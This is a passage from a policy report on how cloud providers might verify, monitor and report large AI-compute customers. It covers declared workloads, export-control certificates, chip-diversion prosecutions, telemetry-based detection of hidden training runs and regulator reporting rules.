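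Megaspeed's filings named a shareholder and a director, and a provider that stopped there would have had a complete form that didn't mention Huang. Asking who hires the chief executive, who lent the money and where the managers work would have been more likely to reveal her or Apex. Huang misled the police about her role, so she might have misled a provider too, but signed answers would have given investigators a statement to check against the company's emails and bank records.

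## Asking what the computing power is for

A provider can know exactly who owns a drug company without knowing what the company is doing with the 10,000 chips it rents. The obvious way to find out is to ask the customer for a declared purpose, which is its own statement of what it will use the computing power for. How much the provider can learn from this statement depends on how specific it has to be.

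| Level of detail | Example | What a checker could test |
|---|---|---|
| Business category | "Pharmaceutical research" | Whether the company is really in that business, from its website, accounts and job advertisements |
| Workload type | "Mostly training new models" | Whether the chips behave as they would for that kind of work, if the contract lets the provider measure them |
| Specific project | "A protein model with 60 billion parameters, trained on 8,000 chips from April to June" | Whether the size, chips and dates fit together, before any work begins |

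The main workload types are training a new model, fine-tuning (adapting an existing model with further training), serving a finished model to users, and scientific computing, such as weather simulation, which may involve no AI model.

A business category is easy to give but nearly useless, because drug companies and chatbot companies can both train chatbots and design proteins. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have made operators collect a customer's "business purpose", and a two-word answer might have been enough. The category would help mainly when it clearly didn't fit the request, for example if a furniture shop wanted 10,000 chips.

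### A sample declaration

The start-up in Texas might sign something like this:

| Line | Declaration | Could the provider confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | We develop medicines. | Mostly, from public sources |
| 2 | We will rent 10,000 H100s for one year. | Yes, from the order and the bills |
| 3 | About 80% of the chip-hours will go on training and the rest on simulations. | Roughly, from hardware measurements |
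| 4 | Our main project is a protein model with 60 billion parameters. We will train it on 8,000 chips from April to June. | The chips and dates, but not the subject or the exact size |
| 5 | We will train it only on protein data. | No, unless the start-up opens its files |
| 6 | Nobody outside the company will choose what the chips run. | No, though support messages or logins might contradict it |
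| 7 | Signed by a director. | Yes |

A provider could test line 4 with a pencil. Eight thousand chips running for 91 days make about 17.5 million chip-hours. If each H100 manages 400 trillion useful operations per second, about 40% of its peak for 16-bit numbers, the project will use:

17.5 million × 3,600 × 400 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10^25 operations

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, a token being one small unit of data (here, roughly one amino acid in a protein). The declared model would therefore work through:

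2.5 × 10^25 ÷ (6 × 60 billion) ≈ 70 trillion tokens

That is a suspiciously high number of tokens for a protein model. ESM3, a large protein model that the start-up EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, used 771 billion distinct tokens, about 1% as many. Text is much more plentiful, and Alibaba trained its Qwen3 language models on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025, so the numbers in line 4 look more like those for a chatbot.

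The start-up may have an innocent explanation. It might plan to go over the same data many times, expect several failed runs, or have ordered too many chips. But the provider now has a precise question to ask, which it would not have had if the start-up had said only "pharmaceutical research".

Customers have a good reason to resist giving this much detail. Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell computing power and also build AI models, and a rival laboratory would not want to tell any of them the size and date of its next model. A law could send the project details to a regulator and give the provider only the workload type. The provider could not then do the calculation above, so the regulator would need staff able to do it.

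### Informing the reader and punishing the liar

A customer's declaration can inform the provider, and it can expose the customer to punishment if it is false. The same statement may serve one purpose well and the other badly. If a customer describes its planned use as "mostly training", the provider learns something useful even from an unsigned email. "We are not working for a foreign army" gives the provider very little information, since everyone will sign it, but a prosecutor could later use it against a customer who was working for one.

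Export control has long relied on the threat of punishment. An end-use certificate is a signed statement of who will use an item and for what. US export regulations forbid making false statements to the government in connection with an export, directly or through another person. A buyer who lies to a seller can therefore break the law if the seller repeats the lie in a licence application. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

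The Texas start-up is in a different position, because it exports nothing and makes its declaration to a private company. If it lies, the provider can sue for breach of contract. Prosecutors might also bring charges under general fraud law. The provider would have been paid in full, but the Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that federal fraud does not require the victim to lose money. It is less clear whether access to rented chips counts as property that fraud law protects. A statute that made a false declaration an offence would avoid that question.

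The wording also affects how easily a false statement can be prosecuted. Line 4 of the sample states a plan, so it would not be a lie just because the plan failed. To convict, a prosecutor would have to prove that when the director signed, the start-up did not intend to train a protein model. Line 6 would be easier to use if it described the present, as in "We have no agreement to let anyone else use these chips." A contract with an outside laboratory, signed the week before, would show that to be false.

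### How a certificate affects what the seller "knows"

A signed certificate also protects the seller under rules that depend on the seller's "knowledge", such as the November 2026 remote access rule. Under the Commerce Department's general guidance, exporters have no duty to "go behind" a customer's statements unless there are warning signs or a specific requirement to do so. A supplier that holds a plausible certificate and has seen nothing to contradict it can reasonably argue that it did not know.

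Once there is a warning sign, the supplier has to look into it. Suppose a customer of the Norwegian data center certifies that it will use its chips only to rank products for an online shop, and then one of its engineers asks for help with a crashed language-model run. The certificate then gives the data center very little defence and may hurt it, since the certificate and the engineer's message together show that the data center knew which use was allowed and had a description of another on file.

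Refusing to make a statement can also count as a warning sign. In its guidance for chip exporters, the Bureau of Industry and Security lists a data center that "does not or cannot affirm" that it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips, and a cloud provider that will not or cannot affirm that its users are not headquartered in China. An exporter can visit a data center to check its power and cooling but has no comparable way to check a cloud provider's users, so the provider's affirmation may be most of the evidence the exporter gets about them.

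A supplier that collected a certificate and asked nothing else would probably fall short of the due diligence that the November rule expects.

### The exemption for recommender systems

The November rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which predict what a person will want to watch or buy next, from its licence requirement. The customer's stated use therefore decides whether the requirement applies. Two Shenzhen companies with the same owners could each rent 1,000 H100s in the Norwegian data center, under the same contract terms and at the same price. The rental would trigger the licence requirement for the company training a chatbot but not for the one ranking videos.

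Under a separate policy from January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment of certain chips before it leaves for China. The tests are meant to confirm the chips' capabilities, and no laboratory test could determine how the buyer will use them.

In its introduction to the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security says the exemption covers systems such as those used by online retailers and social media companies, because these functions "do not pose the same national security threat" as the advanced models the rule is meant to restrict. This is convincing for retailers but less so for social media, because the agency's own list of threats includes weaponised disinformation, and a recommender decides which posts millions of people see.

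The examples describe the companies that use recommenders, and some of those companies also build general models. ByteDance owns TikTok and develops the Doubao chatbot. Alibaba runs online shops and trains Qwen. The data center would not be able to determine whether the exemption applies just from knowing that the customer is a retailer or a social media company.

The test would have to be based on the system itself, and there are at least two ways to draw the line. Under a test based on function, any system that ranks things for users would pass. That could include a general language model used to rank shoes, even though it could also write malicious code. A test based on ability would exclude the language model by passing only systems that can do nothing else. But someone would have to examine the model, and providers normally cannot see their customers' models.

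Hardware measurements may be becoming less useful for telling recommenders from language models as the two designs grow more similar. Older recommenders spend much of their time looking up entries in enormous tables of users and products, while a language model in training spends most of its time multiplying numbers. But in 2024, Meta researchers described recommenders with up to 1.5 trillion parameters, built much like language models and trained with computing power on the scale of GPT-3's.

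A customer could also be truthful about its main use and silent about the rest. Fewer people shop at four in the morning, so a cluster that serves recommendations has idle hours. If a company diverted 5,000 H100s for eight hours a night over 90 nights, it would have:

5,000 × 8 × 90 = 3.6 million chip-hours

DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 language model in 2024, on a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Using the chips only at night might therefore be enough to train a similar model, and the customer's declaration "we run a recommender system" would still be true.

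A cautious data center operator would ask for more than that sentence. It could require the customer to keep the recommender on separate machines, list the models it will train there and their sizes, and certify that it will run nothing else on those machines. It could also require the right to measure activity at night. These terms would make the exemption harder to abuse, but a determined customer could still describe a general model as a recommender.

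Data centers that already serve such customers must settle this before the rule's February 2027 licensing deadline. Morrison Foerster treats how the exemption interacts with that deadline as a separate issue.

### How often end-use statements are false

Nobody knows what share of end-use statements are false. Officials check few exports and tend to pick suspicious ones, so we can infer little about the rest from the failure rate among those checked.

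The checks can be shallow. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the Commerce Department's visits to foreign buyers of sensitive civilian goods. Over three years, the department had followed up about 6% of the licences it granted for countries of concern with a visit. Its officials often did not check whether the buyer was keeping to the licence conditions, and many lacked the technical training to tell. Some buyers did not know the conditions existed. An official could therefore confirm that a computer was at the right address without learning what it was used for.

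Arms dealers have used both forged end-use certificates and genuine ones containing false promises. United Nations investigators reported in 2000 that forged certificates from Togo had helped to supply rebels in Angola. That year a different UN panel described a shipment of 68 tonnes of Ukrainian weapons to Burkina Faso. An official there had signed a genuine certificate promising that the weapons would stay in the country, and the panel concluded that they went on to Liberia. A phone call to the supposed signatory could have exposed the forgeries, but the official in Burkina Faso would have confirmed the certificate.

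#### The Singapore server case

The nearest example for AI chips is a prosecution in Singapore. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) alleges that three officers of a group of companies called Aperia conspired between November 2023 and February 2025 to deceive Dell, Super Micro and Asus by telling them that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers it was buying.

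A fourth defendant controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life. The police accuse him of falsely telling Super Micro that the company would keep its servers and lease them to others. The case shows a weakness in accepting "cloud services" as a purpose, because a customer who gives that answer can explain why a little-known company wants so many chips without disclosing who will use them.

Prosecutors charged three men in February 2025 and Aperia's chief financial officer in April 2026, after an investigation that covered 22 people and companies, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026). They charged four companies in July. In November 2026 they brought 41 charges against a fifth man, a key officer of two companies that had bought 917 servers from Aperia. CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud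 conspiracy* (2026) describes these charges as concerning money laundering by those companies. By 13 November, five people and six companies faced charges, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026), which mentions no convictions.

The statements to the suppliers are central to the prosecution. Lying to a supplier is a crime in Singapore, and each fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison. Sending an American server onward in breach of US export rules is not automatically a crime there, because those rules are not Singapore law. If Dell had never asked who the end user was, prosecutors would have had a much weaker case.

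The statements did not uncover the alleged scheme, though. AsiaOne reports that the investigation began with an anonymous tip, after the suppliers had been receiving the assurances for more than a year. A false statement helps prosecutors only if they can prove who made it and that it was false, and in the Megaspeed investigation the police lacked the evidence.

#### Dummy servers

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes a March 2026 indictment alleging a more elaborate deception by a co-founder of a US server maker, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. Prosecutors say the three arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers, with false papers naming it as the end user, and then to send many of them to China in unmarked boxes.

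The manufacturer audited the buyer in August 2025. According to the indictment, the real servers had already gone to China, so the conspirators filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas. They allegedly reused some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection, and security cameras recorded them using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers from one box to another. These are allegations, and the law presumes the defendants innocent.

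If they are true, the buyer used false papers to pass a document check and tried to pass physical inspections with fake servers. A cloud provider is in a better position than the manufacturer was, because the chips stay in its building and it doesn't need to visit a warehouse to count them. But a cloud customer could still use a decoy, for example by training a real protein model on 500 chips and talking about it often while the other 9,500 did something else.

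### The argument that liars will lie

Cases like these lead some people to think declarations are worthless. A company secretly training a model for a foreign army will write "drug discovery", because it would lose the contract if it told the truth. Honest customers will fill in the form accurately, but they are not the customers the form is meant to catch. A signed form could even do harm if a compliance officer took it as a reason to stop looking.

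This is a strong argument against asking for a business category and filing the answer. Defenders of declarations have several replies, some better than others.

One benefit of asking is that prosecutors can charge someone who lies. Singapore has brought such charges, though no court has yet tested the evidence. It is harder to say whether the prospect of prison deters people, since the rewards can be large. The police allege that one defendant put about S$38 million of criminal proceeds into a S$55 million house.

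A false declaration also gives the provider a baseline to compare with later measurements, so it can notice a mismatch without knowing what the customer is really doing. A company that wants to hide chatbot training therefore needs a cover story about work that would use a similar number of chips in a similar pattern for a similar time. "Protein model" failed that test in the sample declaration before any chips had run, but a careful liar could do the same calculation and choose a better story.

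The third reply is that a formal declaration makes people inside the customer's company talk to each other. Before signing, a director would probably ask the engineers what they plan to run, and an engineer who knows about a secret arrangement might object. This could expose a small team that was hiding something from its managers. It would not help if the managers were involved, and in both the Singapore and American cases the accused include senior people.

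### When honest plans change

Many declarations will become false without anyone lying. An AI laboratory may abandon a design after two weeks because early results are poor, or because a competitor has released a better model for free. The Texas start-up could sign the sample declaration in March, drop its protein model in April, and spend the summer fine-tuning someone else's.

US export regulations treat certifications as continuing, so anyone who has made one must promptly tell the government in writing when a material fact or intention changes. This works for a factory that buys one machine and uses it for ten years. If the rule applied to every project on a research cluster, the start-up might have to send a correction every week. Its lawyers would soon advise it to declare only "AI research and development", which would be too broad to need correcting and too broad to be useful.

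A better rule would require updates only after large changes. The start-up might have to report when a different type of workload takes up most of its chip-hours for a month, when it plans a new training run on more than half the chips, or when an outsider starts choosing the software. It could give ranges instead of exact figures. The law could also protect customers who correct a declaration promptly, so that the start-up has less reason to leave an outdated one in place.

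Because corrections are frequent, a dishonest customer can explain a false declaration by claiming that its plans changed. Comparing dates can help test that claim. If the start-up declared a protein model on 1 March but had hired a team and bought data for a chatbot in January, the change of plan would be hard to believe.

### What the answer adds for different customers

Purpose is the only question a famous customer may answer with something its provider doesn't already know. If the listed drug company states the workload type and names any project that will use most of the chips, the provider gets new information that it can partly test.

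The Texas start-up has probably already told a salesperson what the computing power is for, so a written declaration would mainly give the compliance staff the same information. Signing it would expose the start-up to a penalty for a false statement only if the law, or at least the contract, provided one.

CoreWeave would learn less from a declaration by OpenAI, because the two companies have already announced what the computing power is for. CoreWeave would learn something new only from the details that OpenAI has the most reason to keep private, such as the size of its next model.

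A reseller can truthfully declare that it rents chips to other people, which tells the provider nothing about what the chips will run. The question has to go to whoever chooses the software, so the provider or the reseller must first find out who that is.

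## Monitoring and re-verification after the contract is signed

Suppose the start-up in Texas has passed its identity check, named its owners and signed its declaration about a protein model. Those answers describe the start-up on the day its director signed, and they could become outdated during the year-long contract.

Two duties would keep the answers current. Ongoing monitoring checks whether a customer is using the chips as it declared, and re-verification repeats the earlier checks on identity, ownership and purpose. Bank supervisors make a similar distinction. Finansinspektionen, Sweden's financial regulator, expects firms to keep their customer data up to date and to check whether customers' transactions match expectations.

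Monitoring and re-verification each catch changes that the other misses. If the start-up drops its protein model and opens a chatbot to the public, a new ownership check would find no change, because its directors and shareholders are the same, but the provider's network equipment would record a surge in internet traffic. If the founders instead sell 60% of the company to a group in Shenzhen while the protein model continues training, the chips would draw the same power as before, and only a new ownership check would reveal the sale.

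### Comparing a declaration with the meters

A provider can do much of the comparison without reading any code. Heim and colleagues outline a process that begins before the customer arrives. The provider lists which of the hardware set-ups it sells could efficiently train a very large model. It runs or simulates known jobs on them and records the measurements each kind produces. It then uses these records to set simple cut-offs or to train a classifier, a program that sorts jobs into types. Providers with similar hardware could pool their records.

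The start-up declared that it would train one model on 8,000 of its 10,000 chips from April to June and use the rest of its capacity for simulations. At the end of June, the provider could check this in four steps:

1. Billing records show 10,000 chips for 91 days, or about 21.8 million chip-hours. At 400 trillion useful operations per second, that allows at most about 3 × 10^25 operations, so the start-up cannot have trained anything larger there.
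2. Network data show which servers worked together, because chips that train one model must keep exchanging results. The provider should find a single group of about 1,000 eight-chip servers with little traffic to the internet. Two separate groups of 500 would suggest two models.
3. Power data help to separate training from serving. Training tends to keep the chips steadily busy, while the load from serving users rises and falls with demand.
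4. Counters on the chips record the number formats used in calculations. AI work mostly uses less precise numbers than scientific simulations do, so the counters could show whether the other 2,000 chips really ran simulations. Providers rarely collect this for an individual customer, and their terms of service would have to allow it.

If all four fit, the provider has confirmed the size, timing and type of the work, but it still doesn't know whether the model was trained on protein data or text.

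*Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), a study of a university's GPU cluster, points out that a standard utilisation reading can show 100% when a job occupies only one of the 108 processing units on an A100. A provider that relied on that reading could mistake a nearly idle cluster for a heavily used one. When the customer rents bare metal, as OpenAI does from CoreWeave, the provider also has difficulty collecting readings from inside the machine and is left mainly with billing, network and power data.

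### What the 95% figure measured

Heim and colleagues cite research in which classifiers reached about 95% accuracy. The figure comes from *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022), which used recordings from the MIT Supercloud, a research computing cluster. To make the recordings, Tang, Chen and colleagues ran 3,430 jobs themselves, labelled each one, and logged the chips' power draw, temperature and memory use (*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, 2022).

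All the labelled jobs were AI training, and the classifier identified which type of neural network was being trained, such as an image recogniser or a small language model. It was not tested on distinguishing training from serving, or AI from a weather simulation. So the 95% figure is good evidence that hardware readings contain information about a job, but it does not measure how often a provider would catch a false declaration.

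The figure may also be slightly too high. Many jobs ran on several chips, and Weiss and colleagues appear to have split the recordings into training and test sets by chip rather than by job. If so, the classifier could have been trained on one chip's recording and tested on another chip's recording from the same job.

Heim and colleagues had doubts about applying such results to a commercial cloud. Researchers who run the jobs themselves use more uniform software and data than real customers do. The studies also covered few kinds and sizes of hardware. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

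### Newer tests of training against other work

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether a classifier could tell if a chip was training a model, which is what a provider would want to know. They ran 162 different jobs on nine models of Nvidia GPU and took nine basic readings from each chip once a second. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time, missing about 1% of training runs and wrongly flagging about 3% of the other jobs.

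Taking these readings did not measurably slow the jobs. A more detailed profiling tool that Rahman and Tajdari considered would have made the jobs take at least 13 times as long, which no paying customer would accept. Their classifier was also more than 90% accurate on data center chips it had not trained on. But their largest tests used eight chips in one server, so they do not show how the method would work on 10,000 chips.

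The best evidence so far that training can be detected from a whole building's power use comes from a simulation. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models the electricity supply of a data center running one dominant job. In a large training run, the chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular cycle. By searching for this cycle in five-minute recordings, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of recordings without one. Any other load with a similar cycle would also set it off.

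Another method compares a chip's activity with the work the customer declared. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the electric current of one H200 chip while it did its declared work, then flagged anything that looked different, so the method needs no examples of forbidden work. It caught all 188 bursts of undeclared training mixed into a day of serving, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

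That sounds excellent for one chip. If a provider watched 10,000 chips separately and each had the same false-alarm rate, it would get:

10,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 1,140 false alarms an hour

The provider would have to combine readings from across the cluster, and Kimpson did not test this step. The reference recording must cover everything the customer is allowed to do. When Kimpson recorded only one kind of serving, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. A research laboratory that tries a new design every week could set off alarms every week without breaking any promise.

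### When the customer disguises its work

Accuracy falls when someone tries to disguise training as something else. The accuracy of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier dropped to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguises, which were new to the classifier. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a sensor clamped to the power cable of a single H200 to sort its jobs into training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Depending on the model, they caught their hardest disguise only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule aimed at that disguise raised detection to at least 98%, though a customer could presumably respond with a new one.

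A sensor outside the machine is useful because the customer cannot tamper with it through software. This matters most where the customer controls all the software, as on bare-metal servers, or where a regulator wants to check a company that owns its chips.

Disguising a training run also costs money. The methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%. In small experiments, the only disguise that defeated Kimpson and colleagues' power method needed 93% to 267% more computing to train an equally good model. The start-up's declared training run would cost about $35 million at $2 per chip-hour, so if the same penalty applied at that scale, hiding it would cost another $33 million to $93 million. That disguise hid up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but the method still caught at least 87% of the runs when it had a full day of data.

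A dishonest customer could avoid these costs by declaring that it is training a model and lying only about the subject. Monitoring would still have pushed it to admit that it is training something large, and a safety regulator would want to ask about such customers first.

### Why most alarms could be false

Even when a test is accurate, most of the customers it flags can be honest if dishonest ones are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 8 of 400 high-compute customers are doing something of concern, and that a test is right 95% of the time both for them and for the other customers.

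| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers of concern | 7.6 | 0.4 | 8 |
| Honest customers | 19.6 | 372.4 | 392 |

The test flags about 27 customers, and only 28% of them deserve it:

7.6 ÷ (7.6 + 19.6) ≈ 0.28

One round of 27 cases would be manageable, but monitoring is continuous. If all 400 customers were honest and the provider tested each of them every week, the false alarms in a year would come to:

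400 × 0.05 × 52 = 1,040

Each honest customer would have to explain itself two or three times a year. Faster tests would raise false alarms more often. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a five-minute test with a 1% false-alarm rate, which would give about three false alarms a day at every site, because a day contains 288 five-minute periods. They therefore also combined a day's readings into one verdict, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

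A provider could also require stronger evidence before it flags anyone. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gives a probability, and they expect a cloud provider to choose a stricter cut-off than a regulator looking for secret training would. Suppose a stricter cut-off wrongly flags only 0.5% of honest customers but catches only 80% of customers of concern (both figures are again assumed). One round would flag 6.4 customers of concern and about 2 honest ones, and a year of weekly tests on 400 honest customers would produce 104 false alarms instead of 1,040. However, the round would miss 1.6 of the 8 customers of concern instead of 0.4.

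These calculations assume that each week's errors are independent. In practice, an honest customer with unusual software would probably trigger the alarm every week for the same reason, and the provider could investigate once and record the cause. But a dishonest customer whose work looks ordinary would also pass every week, so repeating the test would not necessarily catch them.

Any one provider would see fewer false alarms. A provider with 12 large customers would get about 31 a year from the original test and could settle most of them with a phone call. An alarm from such a test is reason enough to question the customer, but weak grounds for reporting them to the authorities.

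### What monitoring would add

Since providers already collect most of the data, the new information comes from comparing it with a declaration.

For example, the listed drug company's provider might discover that the company had spent three months training on 8,000 chips. CoreWeave would learn less by monitoring OpenAI, since almost any pattern of use would fit the announced purposes.

Network data could help a provider tell whether a reseller's chips are serving one large user, which identity checks may not reveal. If 5,000 chips exchange data as one group for weeks, a single user is probably behind them, even if the reseller describes its clients as fifty small laboratories. The provider still wouldn't know the user's name, but it would know to ask about a single large user.

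### The confidentiality objection

A customer that keeps the dates and size of its next training run secret from a rival would not want that rival to measure them. Egan and Heim expected rules that significantly affect privacy to provoke an industry backlash, and compared the problem to Apple's 2016 dispute with the FBI over customers' privacy.

Limiting the provider to metadata, such as power use and traffic volumes, is a reasonable and commonly proposed way to keep it from seeing code or data, but metadata can reveal more than it seems to. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research that used physical measurements to recover a neural network's design and even its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Other researchers reconstructed users' text from the way a model divided work among its parts.

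The risk depends partly on how finely the provider measures. Gargiulo and Kulp sampled the current 10 million times a second, while Rahman and Tajdari needed only one reading a second. A law could require the provider to take the coarsest readings that suffice, delete them soon afterward, and keep only a result such as "training, 8,000 chips, April to June". It could also bar compliance staff from sharing that result with the provider's own AI developers. The result would still be commercially sensitive, but the provider can already work out much of it from data it holds.

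Privacy law restricts the use of chip readings less than the use of customer records, because a chip's power draw reveals little about any individual, whereas logs of who signed in from where are often personal data. European law requires a legal basis for each use of such data, so a provider that collected logins for security could not assume it may reuse them for compliance checks. Sending them to a US agency would be harder still, since the EU's highest court has struck down two agreements on transferring personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could instead report a customer from an allied country to that country's government.

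Confidential computing may eventually allow more detailed checks while exposing less of the customer's data. Some modern chips, including the H100, can run code in a sealed environment that the machine's owner can't read, and can produce signed evidence about what ran there. The start-up could use this to prove that it trained on a particular set of files without showing them to its provider. Someone would still have to check that the files contained protein data, perhaps an inspector whom the start-up trusts more than it trusts the provider.

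Such proofs were still immature in 2024. One method that Heim and colleagues mention for proving what data a model was trained on required the developer to share sensitive information with the checker. The same technology can also make monitoring harder. Egan and Heim note that some providers offer it so that they cannot look at a customer's data. The provider can still count chips or measure the building's power use.

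A similar problem arises under European anti-money-laundering rules for businesses that cannot see their clients' transactions. The EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, AMLA (2026), issued draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring in June. According to CMS's *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*, such businesses could review documents, reassess the client at particular stages, and have staff report unusual behaviour. A cloud provider could cheaply set up a similar reporting channel for its own staff. A support engineer who reads that a supposed protein company's language model has crashed could then report the mismatch.

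### How often to repeat the checks

A provider could re-verify its customers at fixed intervals, after particular events, or both. Fixed intervals are easy to plan and to audit, but they leave gaps. If a company is equally likely to change hands on any day, a change just after a check goes unnoticed for almost the whole interval and a change just before the next one is found almost at once. On average, the provider finds out after half the interval:

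- with a check every year, after 6 months
- with a check every five years, after 30 months.

If the provider took six months to notice a change of ownership, the new owner could use about 44 million chip-hours on 10,000 chips, roughly 16 times what DeepSeek reported for training V3. A check every five years would be useless for the start-up in Texas, because its contract would end four years before the first check.

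The European Union's *Article 26 Ongoing monitoring of the business relationship* (2024) requires a bank to update its information on higher-risk customers at least once a year and on everyone else at least every five years. The bank must also review the information when a customer's circumstances change or when it learns a relevant new fact. The article is part of an anti-money-laundering regulation that will apply to most covered businesses from July 2027. US banks have no such fixed schedule and update customer information mainly in response to events. If lawmakers treated high-compute customers as higher risk, the European model would require a check at least once a year and additional checks when circumstances changed or relevant new facts emerged.

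Events can close the gap between checks, but only if the provider hears about them.

| Event | How the provider might find out | What it should check again |
|---|---|---|
| Merger or takeover | News, or notice from the customer | Legal identity, owners, who may sign |
| New parent or major shareholder | A public register in some countries, otherwise the customer | Owners and control |
| Move of headquarters | Notice from the customer, new sign-in locations | Where the managers work |
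| Jump in usage | Its own billing records, immediately | Purpose, and who is using the chips |

A provider can detect a jump in usage on its own. Egan and Heim wanted providers to re-examine a customer that buys more computing than its stated project should need, or whose usage suggests it is training models when it had declared it would be serving them. Monitoring can therefore trigger re-verification. A start-up that doubles its order from 10,000 to 20,000 chips may have a new investor, whom the provider has not checked, as well as a new model.

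A change of shareholder in a private company is the easiest event to miss. The contract can require the customer to report it within, say, ten days. Honest customers will usually comply, but a customer that wants to hide its new owner will not, so a yearly check is still useful. Where public registers list shareholders or controllers, the provider can learn of filed changes sooner. Britain's Companies House, for example, emails anyone who follows a company whenever that company files a change.

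Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 remote access rule also covers later changes in use, which gives data centers a strong reason to watch for these events. Suppose a Shenzhen group buys the Norwegian data center's Danish customer in March, while the customer is renting 1,000 H100s. The data center would then be serving a customer that has a Chinese ultimate parent and is above the threshold, and it would probably need a licence to continue. If it checks owners only in January, it might not find out for ten months, but it would struggle to claim that it couldn't have known about a takeover reported in the newspapers. A customer that already had a Chinese parent could cross the same threshold by going from 700 chips to 800.

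### What re-verification would add

Most repeated checks will add no new information. If 10% of the 400 customers had a significant change of ownership each year (another assumed figure), yearly checks would find changes at 40 customers and none at the other 360.

A provider could avoid much wasted effort by repeating each check only as often as the answer is likely to change. A company's legal identity rarely changes, so a quick check of the company register is enough. A start-up's shareholders may change with every round of investment, so the provider could ask for a new list after each one. Research plans can change within weeks, so metered compute use is a better guide to them than another form.

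The large listed drug company needs the least monitoring, because a takeover would be public before the provider could ask about it. A private start-up needs more, because its provider may have no other way to learn that a new investor has taken control.

With a reseller, the company on the contract may stay the same for years while the users behind it change every month. A reseller that must name its large users should therefore name each new one before that user gets access, with a yearly check that the list is complete.

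## Routine reports about large customers to a regulator

A provider could verify the start-up in Texas, trace its owners and monitor its chips for a year without sharing the results with the government. In a routine report, the provider would send some of those results to a regulator.

A report is routine if a plain fact triggers it, such as the customer's size or location, and the provider files it whether or not anyone suspects wrongdoing. US banks have long filed such reports on cash transactions above $10,000. A restaurant owner who deposits $12,000 of honest takings gets one too. (A suspicious activity report, by contrast, depends on the bank's judgement that something is wrong.)

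Regulators can also get information from providers by inspecting records or making a legal demand. The 2024 proposed IaaS rule would have made each provider keep a written description of its identity checks for Commerce to inspect, and California's vetoed SB 1047 would have let the attorney general ask for seven years of customer records. In both cases the regulator has to ask first, so it needs some reason to think the provider has something worth seeing, whereas providers send routine reports without being asked.

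### The training report in the 2024 proposal

Under the 2024 proposal, which Commerce never made final, a US provider would have had to report any transaction by or for a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large AI model with abilities useful for hacking. Other transactions would have become reportable if a later change meant they could lead to such training.

Providers cannot see what a customer's model can do. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore planned to have the Commerce Secretary publish technical conditions, possibly including an amount of training compute, to determine which models were covered. The bureau defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, which is broad enough to include fine-tuning.

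The word "could" matters a great deal. Suppose the Secretary had set the condition at 10^26 operations, and a laboratory in Seoul rented 10,000 H100s for a year. At 400 trillion useful operations per second, the chips could perform:

10,000 × 400 trillion × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10^26 operations

The laboratory might plan to train fifty small models, all well below the threshold. The provider would arguably still have had to report, because the same contract could result in one model above the threshold. Under this interpretation, the training report is close to a list of large foreign renters.

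The provider has to report only what it has "knowledge" of, which, as in export control, includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. If the Seoul laboratory had said it was forecasting the weather, and nothing suggested otherwise, the provider would probably have had no report to file. If a support engineer had then learned that the laboratory was training a language model, the provider would have had trouble claiming ignorance.

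The provider would have had to file within 15 calendar days of the transaction or of gaining knowledge of it. A foreign reseller would have had 15 days to report to its US provider, which would have had to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction.

Biden's order required the report to include only the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Commerce added a good deal more:

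- the customer's address, email, telephone number, payment details and the internet addresses it connects from
- the estimated number of operations in the training run
- the expected start and completion dates
- the training practices, including the main type of AI chip
- how the customer protects its model from theft, and any relevant security incidents.

The provider would already have the first item from its identity checks. It could estimate the number of operations from the order, though it might need the customer to say when one training run ends and another begins. The last item is probably the only one from which the provider would learn much, since it normally can't see how a customer guards its model weights and would have to ask.

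Commerce could then have sent the provider follow-up questions, and the provider would have had 15 days to answer each request. Often only the customer would have known the answer, but the proposal gave Commerce no way to question the customer directly. If the customer had refused to explain a training run, the provider could have reported the refusal, which would itself have been useful to Commerce.

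The report did not cover American customers or sales by a US provider's foreign subsidiaries, which the bureau proposed not to count as US providers. If the Seoul laboratory had signed with an American company's Irish subsidiary, the deal might have gone unreported, unless the subsidiary counted as a foreign reseller of its parent's service.

### What exporters report under the 2026 rules

The two reporting duties that took effect in 2026 apply to companies that ship chips, and cloud providers are involved mostly as subjects of the reports.

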